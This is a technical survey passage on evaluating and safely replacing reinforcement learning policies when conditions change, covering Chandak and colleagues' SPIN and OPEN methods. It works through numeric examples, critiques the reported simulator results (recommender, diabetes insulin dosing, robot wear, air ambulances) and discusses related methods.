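For the fading treatment, Hoeffding's inequality with 4,000 episodes and weights up to 4 typically gave a lower bound of 0.67 on average performance over the thirty days. Suppose the analyst knows that performance can't fall by more than 0.01 a day. Day 31 comes on average 15.5 days after the logged episodes, so performance that day is at least $0.67-0.155\approx0.51$ with 95% confidence, a level that holds at any sample size. The true value is 0.59. For day 60 the bound is 0.22, and the true value is 0.30 if the decline continues. These bounds need no basis functions, but they depend on the assumed limit being correct.

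*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* has a similar result for the whole distribution of returns. Its Theorem 4 assumes that, for every $\nu$, the probability of a return of at most $\nu$ differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the old and new conditions. Widening the confidence band by $\varepsilon$ on both sides then preserves its finite-sample guarantee. With returns between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the lower bound on the mean drops by at most 0.05. But the lower bound on the average of the worst 10% of returns falls by at least half, because half of those returns could now be zero.

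More recently, *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) proved a bound of this kind for problems with one step per episode. Let $\hat\mu$ be the average observed reward of an action during some period, and $\mu$ its current expected reward. If the expected reward moved by at most $\Delta$ within the period, then with high probability

$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le r+2\Delta ,$$

where $r$ depends on the number of observations and their sample variance. Drift enters twice because it separates the average of the past expected rewards from the current one and also disturbs the variance that goes into $r$. With $r=0.03$ and $\Delta=0.05$, the average can be off by 0.13, and more data reduces only the 0.03.

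This lemma bounds the present value of an action that the learner has tried, so it doesn't forecast the value of an untried policy. Its $\Delta$ is a quantity in the proof, and the algorithm runs without it. An analyst would need a value for $\Delta$ to report the interval, and couldn't get one from the log for a future episode.

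## Replacing a trusted policy only after a test on the future

Someone with a working policy can use confidence intervals for forecasts to decide whether to replace it. Chandak and colleagues designed SPIN ("Safe Policy Improvement for Non-stationary settings") for this decision. It follows the Seldonian template of searching for a candidate policy on one part of the data and testing it on another, but its test compares forecasts, using confidence intervals from the wild bootstrap.

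### The safety condition

Let $\pi_s$ be the trusted policy, for example a doctor's original prescription, and let $A(D)$ be the policy that the algorithm returns after analysing the log $D$. SPIN aims for

$$\Pr\big(\rho_{k+\delta}(A(D))\ge\rho_{k+\delta}(\pi_s)\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

If the algorithm keeps $\pi_s$, the two performances are equal and the condition holds, so the algorithm can violate the condition only by switching policies. An algorithm that never switches always meets the condition but never improves performance, so Chandak and colleagues also measure how much SPIN improves on $\pi_s$.

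The condition limits how often the algorithm makes a bad switch, but not what share of its switches are bad. Suppose every candidate the search proposes is slightly worse than the trusted policy, and the test wrongly accepts 5% of them. The condition then holds at $\alpha=0.05$, even though every switch is a mistake. A user who sees SPIN switch therefore can't conclude that the new policy is better with 95% probability.

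### Why the trusted policy needs a forecast too

When the rules change, the trusted policy's performance changes too. Suppose it has improved by 0.01 a day, from 0.40 to 0.69 over thirty days, while an alternative has stayed at 0.65. The trusted policy's past average is only 0.545, so the alternative would pass a test on averages. But the trusted policy will be worth 0.70 on day 31, so switching would be a mistake. The test can also wrongly reject the alternative. The fading treatment has a past average of 0.745, so the same alternative would fail against it, although the treatment will be worth only 0.59 on day 31.

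SPIN therefore computes a lower bound $L$ on the candidate's future performance and an upper bound $U$ on that of the trusted policy. Each bound may fail with probability $\alpha/2$, and SPIN switches only if $L>U$. If both bounds are correct, then

$$\rho_{k+\delta}(\pi_c)\ge L>U\ge\rho_{k+\delta}(\pi_s),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the candidate. A bad switch requires at least one wrong bound, and the probability of that is at most $\alpha/2+\alpha/2=\alpha$. This argument, called the union bound, doesn't need the two errors to be independent. That matters because both bounds use the same test episodes.

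Using two separate bounds makes the test stricter than necessary. Suppose both forecasts have normal errors with the same standard error $s$. At $\alpha=0.05$, the two bounds require the candidate's forecast to exceed the trusted policy's by $2\times1.96\,s=3.92\,s$. If the errors are independent, a direct test of the difference would require only $1.645\sqrt2\,s\approx2.33\,s$. The direct test would accept a very slightly worse candidate almost 5% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for the two bounds. Even if the errors are correlated, two accurate normal bounds would accept such a candidate at most 2.5% of the time.

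### One round of SPIN

SPIN repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy for $\delta$ episodes and record the probability of each action.
2. Split the new episodes between a training set and a test set, and add them to the older episodes in each.
3. Search the training set for the candidate with the highest lower bound on future performance.
4. Compute $L$ and $U$ on the test set.
5. Run the candidate next if $L>U$. Otherwise run the trusted policy.

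An example with invented numbers shows why the search uses the lower bound instead of the forecast itself.

| Policy | Forecast | Standard error | Bound for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 0.59 | 0.02 | At most 0.63 |
| Candidate A | 0.80 | 0.10 | At least 0.60 |
| Candidate B | 0.72 | 0.03 | At least 0.66 |

A has the higher forecast but would probably fail the test. B would probably pass.

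The search adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the lower bound, so it needs the derivative of a bootstrap percentile. A percentile comes from sorting the resampled results, and a very small change in the policy doesn't change their order. The program can therefore use the derivative of the resampled result at that percentile.

As in Prognosticator, the search gives a bonus for randomness, which keeps later importance weights manageable. The safety test does not include this bonus.

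SPIN's implementation differs from the stated condition in some details. When a policy will run for several episodes, SPIN tests its average performance over all $\delta$ of them, so a policy that passes may still do worse in a particular episode. The printed pseudo-code also halves $\alpha$ twice, once when it requests each bound and again when it computes the percentile. If the experiments used that version, the permitted error rate was 2.5%, not 5%.

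The paper is also unclear about which policy serves as the benchmark after a switch. It describes an accepted candidate as an update of the safe policy, but the experiments measure every policy against the original one. The choice matters when conditions change. Suppose policy A beats the original by 0.7 to 0.6 in May and becomes the new benchmark. By June, the original would be worth 0.8 and A only 0.5. A new candidate worth 0.6 would then replace A, even though the original would be better.

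### Recommendations and insulin doses

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on two simulators. In the first, a recommender system chooses items for a user, and the reward for each item follows a seasonal cycle. The trusted policy picks each item with probability proportional to its initial reward.

The second simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes, using an open-source version of a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each episode is one day, in steps of one minute. The policy sets the insulin injection before a meal by the formula

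$$\text{injection}=\frac{\text{current glucose}-\text{target glucose}}{CF}+\frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}.$$

The first term corrects the current glucose level and the second covers the meal. For example, if glucose is 60 units above target, the meal is 60 grams, $CF=30$ and $CR=10$, the dose is $2+6=8$ units. The algorithm tunes $CF$ and $CR$. The trusted policy uses values that are nearly optimal at first, as a doctor might set them at the initial visit. The researchers then make the patient's insulin sensitivity and other body parameters oscillate between two known configurations.

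The speed of change ranged from 0 (no change) to 3, and the safety level was 95%. The baseline was the stationary algorithm from *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, which tests average past performance. At each speed, each algorithm ran with 1,000 combinations of settings, including the batch size $\delta$, the length of the search and the number of terms in the Fourier basis. Each combination ran ten times for the recommender and once for diabetes. The reported results are averages over all the combinations, because users rarely know the best settings in advance.

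The table gives the recommender results. Each cell shows how often the policy in use was worse than the trusted one, followed by the normalised improvement over the trusted policy.

| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, half the data for testing | 0.0%, 0.62 | 4.7%, 0.28 | 6.4%, 0.21 | 6.6%, 0.18 |
| SPIN, a quarter for testing | 0.0%, 0.56 | 3.6%, 0.22 | 5.1%, 0.17 | 5.4%, 0.14 |
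| SPIN, three quarters for testing | 0.0%, 0.48 | 4.6%, 0.29 | 6.5%, 0.21 | 7.0%, 0.19 |
| SPIN, search by forecast alone | 0.2%, 0.70 | 4.9%, 0.28 | 6.3%, 0.24 | 7.1%, 0.19 |
| Stationary test | 0.0%, 0.85 | 19.8%, 0.12 | 15.3%, 0.07 | 11.9%, 0.07 |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4%, 0.73 | 37.6%, 0.22 | 40.2%, 0.16 | 38.6%, 0.19 |

When the environment doesn't change, the stationary test improves performance more than SPIN does, 0.85 against 0.62, because SPIN's forecasts are noisier from estimating a trend that isn't there. When the environment changes, SPIN improves performance at least twice as much as the stationary test and has far fewer safety violations.

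The best evidence for the safety test is the comparison with the version without it. That version's average improvement is close to SPIN's at speeds 1 to 3, but it runs a worse policy almost 40% of the time. Searching for the highest lower bound seems much less important than the test, since searching by forecast alone improved performance at least as much at every speed, with nearly the same violation rates.

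The paper shows the diabetes results only as a plot. SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5%, while the stationary test's rate rose above 5% when the patient's body changed. Both methods improved performance by similar amounts. Chandak and colleagues explain that the stationary test sometimes found better policies than SPIN did, but its switches to worse policies cancelled the gain.

Diabetes is meant as the harder test because it can violate the trend assumption, but the violation may be mild. If the body parameters oscillate regularly, a fixed policy's performance repeats with the same period, however complicated the physiology. A Fourier basis suits such a trend, and the only error comes from using too few terms. A patient who gradually develops another illness would be a harder case.

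The diabetes failure rate is also less exact than the recommender's, because nobody knows a policy's true performance in that simulator. For each episode, the researchers compare the average return of all accepted candidates with that of the trusted policy. If the candidates' average is lower, the failure rate is the share of runs that had switched; otherwise it is zero. This method can miss switches to a worse policy. Suppose 30% of runs have switched to a policy that is better by 0.2, and 10% to one that is worse by 0.2. The accepted candidates are better on average, so the measured failure rate is zero, although 10% of runs are using a worse policy.

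### Why slow change caused the most errors

The stationary test failed most often at the lowest nonzero speed of change, 19.8% of the time, and its failure rate fell to 11.9% at the highest speed. According to the paper, faster change makes rewards fluctuate more, which widens the confidence intervals, so the test accepts fewer candidates and the trusted policy stays in use more often.

Suppose a candidate's average advantage over 100 past episodes is 0.12, but conditions have changed and it is now worse than the trusted policy. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, a one-sided 95% test accepts any average above 0.082, including this one. If larger fluctuations raise the standard deviation to 1, the threshold rises to 0.165 and the test rejects the candidate. It then avoids the mistake only because the data are too noisy, not because it predicts the future any better.

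Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow change can be more "deceptive" than fast change, contrary to the common view that assuming stationarity is harmless when change is slow. Their results support this at the speeds they tested, but it can't hold at every speed. The failure rate was zero without change, so for a log of fixed length it must approach zero as change becomes slow enough. The failure rate is highest at some intermediate speed, which depends on the noise and the length of the log.

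### How far the 5% can be trusted

SPIN exceeded 5% at speeds 2 and 3 in every split the researchers tried. With half the data used for testing, the rates were 6.4% and 6.6%, each averaged over 10,000 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Accurate normal bounds would keep the rate below 2.5%, not just below 5%, so the actual bounds must have missed the true performance considerably more often than they should have.

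One possible cause is that the theorem behind the intervals holds only as the number of episodes goes to infinity. Another is that the researchers deliberately included bases with too few terms to fit the trend. The average over 1,000 settings may also hide large differences. A rate of 6.6% could mean 6.6% in every setting, or 2% in four fifths of the settings and 25% in the rest. The published averages don't distinguish these cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital that had to choose one setting.

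When Chandak and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, reviewers questioned the trend assumption, and one asked how it relates to limits on how fast the rules change. The researchers replied that there is probably no direct link. Such a limit bounds performance in the next episode using only the latest performance, whereas under the trend assumption the whole history helps to determine the curve.

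Another reviewer asked how many real problems have such a trend. The researchers answered that users can check the fit before applying the method, and that even an inexact trend is probably better than a horizontal line. The recommender results support the second claim for seasonal change, but the treatment that stopped declining on day 30 is a counterexample. The same reviewer asked how much data the method needs and what happens if the resampling fails. The researchers replied that there was no exact answer, because bootstrap bounds are approximate.

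The guarantee doesn't cover sudden changes, and Chandak and colleagues say in a later summary of the work that the method might not be ideal for such changes. A sudden change doesn't always make the decision wrong, because the safety condition compares the two policies. If the change lowers both policies' performance by 0.2, the better one is still better. But the decision can be wrong if the change affects the policies differently, as when a robot's arm is damaged and only the new policy relies on that arm.

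All the evidence comes from simulators, and the paper warns that real change may look different. A more recent diabetes study shows how easily a safety result can fail outside the conditions that produced it. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe learning algorithms on simulated patients across three diabetes types and three age groups. Policies that met their safety constraints in training often violated them on patients they had not seen. Filtering out unsafe actions with a learned model of the patient increased the time that glucose stayed in the healthy range by 13–14% for strong algorithms. The study changes the patient instead of following one patient over time, so it doesn't test SPIN's assumption.

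### Repeated tests and reused data

SPIN's 5% error limit applies to one update, and the risk adds up over repeated updates, as in the stationary case. A diabetes program that considers a new policy every eight days runs about 45 tests a year. To keep the chance of at least one bad switch at 5% for the year, each test could allow only about a 0.11% chance of error, or 0.056% for each bound. With normal errors, the bounds would lie 3.26 standard errors from the forecasts instead of 1.96. The program would also need many more than the 500 resamples that SPIN uses, because 0.056% of 500 is less than one resample.

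The tests also share data. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that each test should ideally use fresh episodes, but SPIN reuses all its old test data to get narrower intervals. Reuse is hard to avoid in a changing environment because the test must estimate a trend. If a batch has eight episodes and half go to testing, each round supplies only four fresh test episodes, too few to estimate the trend reliably.

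Successive tests then depend on each other, as in the stationary algorithm, although the theorem behind the intervals assumes independent trajectories. The researchers argue that the resulting error can be negligible compared with the error from assuming stationarity. This is plausible because SPIN had far fewer violations than the stationary test. But they didn't run a version with fresh test data, so we can't tell how much of SPIN's excess over 5% comes from reusing test data.

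Even without drift, if an analyst computes an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, using all the data so far, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%. This is almost four times the stated 5% error rate, though it is well below the union bound of 50% because successive intervals share most of their data.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals $[L_t,U_t]$ that all contain the true value $\theta$ at the same time with high probability:

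$$\Pr\big(\theta\in[L_t,U_t]\ \text{for all } t\big)\ge1-\alpha .$$

A confidence sequence lets the analyst check the result after every observation and stop whenever it is clear. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) uses this for "gated deployment", in which the old policy collects data and the operator deploys the new one once the sequence shows that it is better. The method covers problems with one decision per episode and assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution.

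*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Its intervals hold at every sample size, even if earlier results determine the behaviour policy, as they do in SPIN. The intervals also don't depend on the largest possible importance weight. In the paper's example, a trial gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but gives it to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Most weights are then 5, but an interval based on the maximum would have to allow for a weight of 1,000.

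Confidence sequences make repeated testing safe, even when rewards drift, as long as the drift doesn't depend on the actions. Under drift, though, they cover the policy's average value so far, not its value in the next episode, so they don't replace the forecast. These results are also limited to one decision per episode.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies developers who keep modifying a machine learning model and test each version on the same data. Earlier methods divide the permitted error among all the versions and report only coarse test results, so that developers can't fit their changes to the test set. Successive versions tend to make similar predictions, so their test errors are correlated. The new procedures account for this correlation and approved many more beneficial changes while still controlling the error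 rate. A similar correction might suit SPIN, whose successive candidates may also resemble each other, but it would have to work for forecasts too.

### Making better use of each test

Much of the later work on safe policy improvement assumes fixed rules and tries to get more from the same data. *CSPI-MT* (2024) does this by testing several candidate policies at once, each of which acts when a score passes a different cutoff. With noisy data, a single chosen cutoff often fails its safety test, and the old policy stays in place. The paper computes lower bounds that hold for several cutoffs simultaneously, so the algorithm has more than one chance to find an improvement.

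*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) had already tested several candidates, using a rule that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted policies that are unsafe. SPIN's condition does not limit this share. However, the 2018 rule allows more errors in total if the algorithm accepts many policies.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tests the difference between the new and old policies directly, which is less conservative than bounding each one separately. Its learner may also abstain when the data don't favour either action, leaving the choice to the old policy. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the chance of returning a worse policy stayed at or below 5%. SPIN could use the same idea by subtracting the old policy's estimate from the new policy's in each episode and forecasting the difference. Fluctuations that affect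 both policies equally would cancel, and if both policies' trends can be expressed in the same basis, so can the trend in their difference.

SPIN's decision is also all or nothing. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to determine how far a new policy may depart from it, given the risk the user accepts. Its guarantee on that risk holds for finite samples and any bounded loss, so the new policy can start acting cautiously before there is enough evidence to switch fully. The method doesn't extrapolate a trend in performance.

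Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine a test against a baseline with a "shield" that blocks actions likely to lead to unsafe states. They build the shield from the same fixed dataset, plus knowledge of which states are unsafe. The shield improved average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. It also addresses a risk that SPIN's condition does not, because a policy can beat the trusted one on average and still enter dangerous states more often.

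New applications still often assume fixed conditions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the search-and-test template to training language models. Its guarantee holds only if users' prompts have the same distribution in training and in use, and the paper leaves changes in that distribution to future work.

### Later methods for changing conditions

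Inventory management is a favourable case for testing under drift. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a shop that regularly updates its ordering rule while demand changes. A language model writes candidate rules as code, and the system replays each one on recent demand and compares its costs with those of a reference rule that the manager considers suitable for the coming period. If the system can't certify any other rule as safe, the shop uses the reference rule.

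Replay needs no importance weights because the system can calculate what any rule would have cost, given the demand. This requires a complete record of past demand, which can be hard to get because a shop that runs out of stock often doesn't know how many more customers would have bought something.

Huang and colleagues distinguish the gain on replayed data from the gain in the coming period. Their guarantee assumes that replay results carry over to deployment, that the confidence intervals remain valid even though earlier results guide the search, and that the search finds good rules often enough. The carry-over assumption links the past to the future, as SPIN's trend assumption does. The system won 83% of comparisons with five standard ordering rules on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data. These figures show that it often reduces costs, but they don't measure how often it deploys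 a rule worse than the reference.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts treatments step by step, with the standard of care as the fallback, and considers sudden changes and gradual drift in the patient population. Under gradual drift, the data used to calibrate the safety limits become outdated during the study. The researchers therefore alternate between the new method and the standard of care so that some of the calibration data are always recent. SPIN could benefit from the same practice. After a switch, it must estimate the trusted policy's performance from importance weights, and using that policy on occasional days would provide direct evidence.

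Other recent work defines safety as staying out of dangerous states and adjusts the limits on the agent's behaviour as conditions change. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the risk that the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt, which can cause temporary violations even if the agent eventually learns the new conditions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) combines that idea with predictions of future conditions and a budget for violations. In its simulations, fixed limits reduced violations but remained vulnerable when conditions changed strongly, and adaptive limits had the fewest violations.

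*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulated driving task in which cars merge into traffic. As conditions changed more often, the collision rates of two standard learning algorithms rose from about 5.5% to 19.1% and 16.6%. Safety limits based on forecast conditions cut collisions by more than 90% in every setting. Faster change had the opposite effect in the SPIN experiments, where it reduced the failures of the stationary test. This difference fits the explanation of those failures, since the driving agents without safety limits had no trusted policy to return to when the data became noisy.

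## Changes caused by the agent's own actions

SPIN's trend forecasts assume that the agent's own actions don't cause the change. Chandak's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems* (2022), lists this assumption as a limitation of the method. The assumption fails for a machine that wears out with use and for a recommender system that shapes its users' tastes.

### A robot that can walk or run

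In their paper on action-dependent change, Chandak and colleagues describe a robot that does one task a day. It earns 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, because running finishes the task sooner. But running wears down the motors, which lowers all later returns, whether the robot walks or runs.

Suppose each run cuts all later returns by 1%. On any single day, running earns 25% more than walking, whatever the condition of the motors. But from day 24, a robot that always runs earns less than the 8 a day earned by one that always walks. The walking robot overtakes it in total reward on day 48, with 384 against 383, and after a year has 2,920 against 974. An algorithm that treats the wear as externally caused would choose running every day and so make the damage worse.

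The same error makes forecasts wrong. Suppose the behaviour policy $\beta$ ran with probability 0.1 on each of 100 logged days, and the evaluation policy $\pi$ runs with probability 0.9. With new motors, the value of $\pi$ is $0.9\times10+0.1\times8=9.8$. Under $\beta$ the motors lose 0.1% a day on average, so by the end of the log the value of $\pi$ is about 8.9. Extrapolating a perfectly fitted trend gives 8.0 for day 201. But if $\pi$ takes over on day 101, the motors lose 0.9% a day, and the value of $\pi$ falls to 3.6 by day 201.

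If $\beta$ stays in use, it will be worth 6.7 on day 201. A test that compares trend forecasts would therefore replace a policy worth 6.7 with one worth 3.6, and a longer log would only increase the test's statistical confidence in the change. Forecasts can also be too low, as the one for walking is when the log comes from a robot that mostly runs.

### A fixed rule for how performance changes

Chandak and colleagues address this problem with OPEN ("off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains"). OPEN learns a rule that predicts a policy's next performance from its current one, instead of fitting a curve over time. In the toy example, the performance of $\pi$ falls by 1% after a run and stays the same after a walk. This rule stays fixed as the motors change, a property Chandak and colleagues call higher-order stationarity.

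Formally, let $m$ be any MDP in which $\pi$ has performance $x$, and let $\pi'$ be the policy that runs in episode $i$. The assumption is that

$$\Pr\big(\rho_{i+1}(\pi)=y\mid M_i=m;\,\pi'\big)=\Pr\big(\rho_{i+1}(\pi)=y\mid \rho_i(\pi)=x;\,\pi'\big),$$

with the same probabilities in every episode. So the current performance of $\pi$ must predict its next performance as well as a full description of the MDP would. The toy robot satisfies this because the performance of $\pi$ is always 9.8 times the remaining strength of the motors.

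Passive change is the special case in which $\pi'$ makes no difference. The assumption also allows jumps that follow a pattern.

One past value isn't always enough to predict the next, because performance that follows a seasonal cycle passes through the same value while rising and while falling. Two consecutive values show the direction, and for a pure sine wave with a known period and mean, they determine the next value exactly. OPEN can therefore use several past performances, though its theory covers only the case of one.

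### Weighting the log twice

Like the trend forecasts, OPEN first uses importance sampling to compute an estimate $\hat\rho_i(\pi)$ of how $\pi$ would have performed in each past episode $i$. The analyst can't learn the rule just by comparing consecutive estimates, because the actions of $\beta$ caused the changes between them.

OPEN corrects for this by multiplying the estimate for episode $i+1$ by the importance weight $w_i$ of episode $i$. The table shows the effect for a robot with new motors.

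| Action on day 1 | Probability under $\beta$ | Weight | Performance of $\pi$ on day 2 | Weighted performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.1 | 9 | 9.702 | 87.318 |
| Walk | 0.9 | 1/9 | 9.8 | 1.089 |

Without the weight, the average for day 2 is 9.790, the performance of $\pi$ after a day under $\beta$. With the weight, the average is $0.1\times87.318+0.9\times1.089=9.712$, which equals $9.8\times0.991$, the performance of $\pi$ after a day under $\pi$.

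Chandak and colleagues prove this in general. If $\pi$ has performance $x$ in the MDP $m$, then

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[\rho_{i+1}(\pi)\mid\rho_i(\pi)=x\big]=\mathbb E_\beta\big[w_i\,\hat\rho_{i+1}(\pi)\mid M_i=m\big].$$

The proof applies importance sampling to two consecutive episodes at once. Their joint probability is the probability of the first trajectory, times the probability of the next MDP given that trajectory, times the probability of the second trajectory. The middle factor is the same under both policies, so it cancels, just as the transition probabilities cancel within an episode. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how running wears the motors. The remaining weight is $w_iw_{i+1}$, and $\hat\rho_{i+1}(\pi)$ already includes $w_{i+1}$.

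The middle factor cancels only if the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to the policy that chose them. Research on performative reinforcement learning drops this condition. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each policy has its own transition and reward functions, and the goal is to find the policy that does best in the environment it creates. For example, a shop's customers might buy more as soon as they hear of a new refund policy, even if they never return anything. A log made under the old policy doesn't contain this response, so no weighting of the log can recover it.

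An action's effects must also show up in the next episode's rules. If damage from running appeared only two days later, and the motors' current condition showed no sign of it, the correction would need the weights of more episodes.

OPEN doesn't need the second weight when the analyst knows the change is passive. When $\pi$ itself produced the log, all the weights are 1 and the cause of the change doesn't affect the forecast.

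### Noise that flattens the slope

The remaining step is to regress next performance on current performance. The input should be $\rho_i(\pi)$, but the analyst has only the noisy estimate $\hat\rho_i(\pi)$. Unlike noise in the output, which averages out, noise in the input makes the fitted line too flat because it spreads the points horizontally without any matching vertical change.

If the noise is independent of everything else, the fitted slope tends to

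$$\theta\times\frac{\text{variance of performance}}{\text{variance of performance}+\text{variance of noise}},$$

where $\theta$ is the true slope. With a variance of 1 for performance and 9 for the noise, the slope shrinks to a tenth of its true value, however long the log is. Suppose the true slope is 0.9 and performance is now 1 above its mean. After five episodes it should still be about 0.59 above. The regression finds a slope of 0.09 and predicts that performance will be almost back at its mean after one episode.

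Importance sampling easily produces this much noise. For the toy robot with new motors, the estimate of $\pi$'s performance is 90 after a run and 0.89 after a walk. Its variance is about 715, while the performance falls only from 9.8 to 8.9 over the whole log.

To derive their version of this formula, Chandak and colleagues assume that the errors in the input and the output are uncorrelated. That is doubtful when $\beta$ differs from $\pi$, because the weight $w_i$ then appears in both. For the toy robot, the shared weight cancels most of the flattening, and a line through the origin has a slope of about 0.970, compared with the true slope of 0.991. The difference is still serious in a long forecast, because after 100 days a slope of 0.970 leaves about 5% of the current performance, while the true slope leaves 40%.

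### An earlier estimate as an instrument

Economists deal with noisy inputs by using an instrumental variable, a quantity that correlates with the true input but not with the error in its measurement. OPEN can use the previous episode's estimate, $\hat\rho_{i-1}(\pi)$, as the instrumental variable. This estimate correlates with current performance if performance doesn't change arbitrarily between episodes.

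The estimate $\hat\rho_{i-1}(\pi)$ is uncorrelated with the error in $\hat\rho_i(\pi)$, even though the actions in episode $i-1$ help determine the next MDP. Importance sampling is correct on average in every MDP, so the error in $\hat\rho_i(\pi)$ has mean zero whatever happened in episode $i-1$.

If the rule is a line through the origin, the instrument gives the estimate

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i\hat\rho_{i-1}(\pi)\,w_i\,\hat\rho_{i+1}(\pi)}{\sum_i\hat\rho_{i-1}(\pi)\,\hat\rho_i(\pi)} .$$

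Suppose, in the earlier example with slope 0.9, that performance is measured from its mean and $\pi$ is the policy that produced the log. Estimates one episode apart have a covariance of 0.9, and estimates two episodes apart have a covariance of 0.81, so their ratio is 0.9, the correct slope. Ordinary regression instead divides 0.9 by the total variance of 10, which gives 0.09. Using the instrument avoids the noise variance because no estimate is multiplied by itself. It also removes the problem of the shared weight, since $w_i$ is not part of $\hat\rho_{i-1}(\pi)$.

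Chandak and colleagues do this in two stages, which also works for nonlinear rules. They first predict each episode's performance from the earlier estimate, which removes much of the noise, and then regress the next episode's performance on these predictions. To forecast, OPEN applies the learned rule repeatedly, using each prediction as the input for the next episode, so small errors in the rule build up. If the analyst estimates the toy robot's slope as 0.981, the forecast for 100 days ahead is 15% of current performance instead of the correct 40%.

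### The weighted version and its guarantees

The second weight increases the variance, because $w_i\hat\rho_{i+1}(\pi)$ contains the weights of two whole episodes. OPEN therefore fits the logged returns $G_i$ and weights the squared errors, as the weighted trend forecast does:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde\varphi&=\arg\min_\varphi\sum_i w_i\big(g(\hat\rho_{i-1}(\pi);\varphi)-G_i\big)^2,\\
\tilde\theta&=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i w_iw_{i+1}\big(f(g(\hat\rho_{i-1}(\pi);\tilde\varphi);\theta)-G_{i+1}\big)^2 .
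\end{aligned}$$

The function $g$ removes noise from the current performance, and $f$ predicts the next performance. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes nothing, so each weight matters only as a share of the total.

Chandak and colleagues prove that both versions are consistent, meaning that the estimated parameter converges to the true one as the number of episodes grows. They assume that:

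- Performance follows a fixed rule that needs only one past value.
- The ratio of action probabilities under $\pi$ and $\beta$ stays below some constant.
- Consecutive estimates $\hat\rho_{i-1}(\pi)$ and $\hat\rho_i(\pi)$ are correlated.
- Both $f$ and $g$ are linear.

The proof also requires the average of the products $\hat\rho_{i-1}(\pi)\hat\rho_i(\pi)$ to stay away from zero as the log grows, which a non-zero correlation in each episode doesn't guarantee. In the toy example, the motors keep wearing out and returns shrink towards zero. Late episodes then add almost nothing to the sums, and the error in the slope stops shrinking. The theorem is therefore better suited to systems that keep fluctuating than to systems that wear out permanently.

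The weighted version reduces the variance but can't make up for missing data. For the toy robot, two runs in a row have a combined weight of 81, and two walks 1/81. By a standard approximation, 2,000 logged days are equivalent to only about 30 equally weighted pairs of days. About 40% of 100-day logs contain no two runs in a row, although $\pi$ runs on both days of a pair 81% of the time.

Longer episodes make the variance much worse. In the two-action example from the start, the combined weight of two ten-step episodes varies as much as the weight of a single twenty-step episode. A weak instrument also adds variance. If consecutive estimates barely correlate, the denominator of $\hat\theta$ can be close to zero, which makes $\hat\theta$ erratic.

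### Tests on four simulators

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on four simulated problems.

| Problem | How the rules change | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Toy robot | Running wears the motors | Active |
| Hill-climbing car | The engine weakens in proportion to the car's average speed in each episode | Active |
| Type 1 diabetes | The patient's body parameters oscillate between two configurations | Passive |
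| Air ambulances | The rate of urgent calls oscillates, and ambulances get slower the more they fly | Hybrid |

The last problem uses a simulator based on real data from a conflict region. A controller dispatches four ambulances across 34 zones to calls of three priority levels. Sending an ambulance to a minor call may leave none for an urgent one.

In each trial, the behaviour policy ran for 2,000 episodes, and each method then predicted the evaluation policy's performance over the next 200. To find the true performance, the researchers copied the simulator after the 2,000 episodes and averaged the evaluation policy's performance over 30 possible futures. They ran 30 trials for each method at each speed of change.

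OPEN competed with three methods:

- Weighted importance sampling on the whole log, which ignores change.
- The same estimator on the most recent 400 episodes.
- The weighted version of Prognosticator, with a Fourier basis.

The results are plots of absolute bias and mean squared error. Weighted importance sampling did well when there was no change, but its bias grew as change became faster. Prognosticator followed the changes better, and OPEN generally did better still. When change was fast, OPEN's variance sometimes raised its mean squared error.

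OPEN also beat Prognosticator on the diabetes problem and on a passive version of the toy robot, where the second weight has no purpose. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's sensitivity to the number of Fourier terms. So part of OPEN's advantage must come from how it forecasts rather than from the correction for active change. The researchers didn't test OPEN without the second weight, so they didn't measure how much that correction contributes.

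The bias plots are also imprecise. Each value comes from the average prediction over 30 trials, so even an unbiased method would show an absolute bias of about 15% of the standard deviation of its predictions. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is less biased than another.

Three of the problems favoured importance sampling because their behaviour policy was an equal mixture of the evaluation policy and random actions, so no single ratio could exceed 2. A hospital's existing protocol would rarely be that close to the new policy.

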